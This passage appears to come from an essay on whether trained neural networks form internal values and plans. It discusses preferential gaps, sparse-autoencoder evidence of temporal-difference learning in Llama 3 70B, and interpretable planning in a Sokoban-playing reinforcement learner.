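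Forced choices also hide the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. A model that has to pick between two outcomes might choose each one half the time, whether it ranks them equally or cannot compare them. Researchers could tell these cases apart by slightly improving one outcome. Even a small improvement should shift the model's answers if it ranks the outcomes equally, but might change nothing if it has a preferential gap.

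### Looking for values and plans inside networks

Evidence for internal values is stronger when researchers change a state inside a network and observe the effect, as Can Demircan and colleagues did in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave Meta's language model Llama 3 70B simple tasks in which it could learn from rewards described in its input. The model had only been trained to predict text, and its connections did not change during the tasks, so any learning had to happen in its temporary internal activity.

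Demircan and colleagues used a tool that separates this activity into simpler features. Some of the features closely matched the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning. Interfering with these features disrupted the model's representations of prediction errors and action values, which suggests that the features help to compute them.

This bears directly on the second claim and is some of the best evidence that training can produce represented values without anyone asking for them. But these values covered small tasks with explicit rewards and lasted only as long as the input, so we cannot conclude that the model has a utility function that guides everything it does. It may have learned to track values because doing so helps it predict text about agents who learn from rewards.

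Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for internal search in a reinforcement learner in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. It had no built-in model of the game, but its network could perform several rounds of computation before each move. The researchers could read off from its internal activity where it was going to walk and which way it would push each box. By altering this activity, they could make the agent follow a different plan.

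The agent seems to have formed, checked and revised plans before acting, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by search. However, a network can represent where it will push a box without representing how good that push is. The agent also estimated value, but its designers had trained it to do so as part of an actor–critic method.

In both experiments, the researchers examined networks that had already learned. To test the analogy with evolution, they would have to train otherwise identical networks on different numbers of tasks, with different penalties for size and computing time, and then check which ones came to depend on internal values. Experimenters can control all of these conditions for neural networks, but not for the ancestors of living animals.
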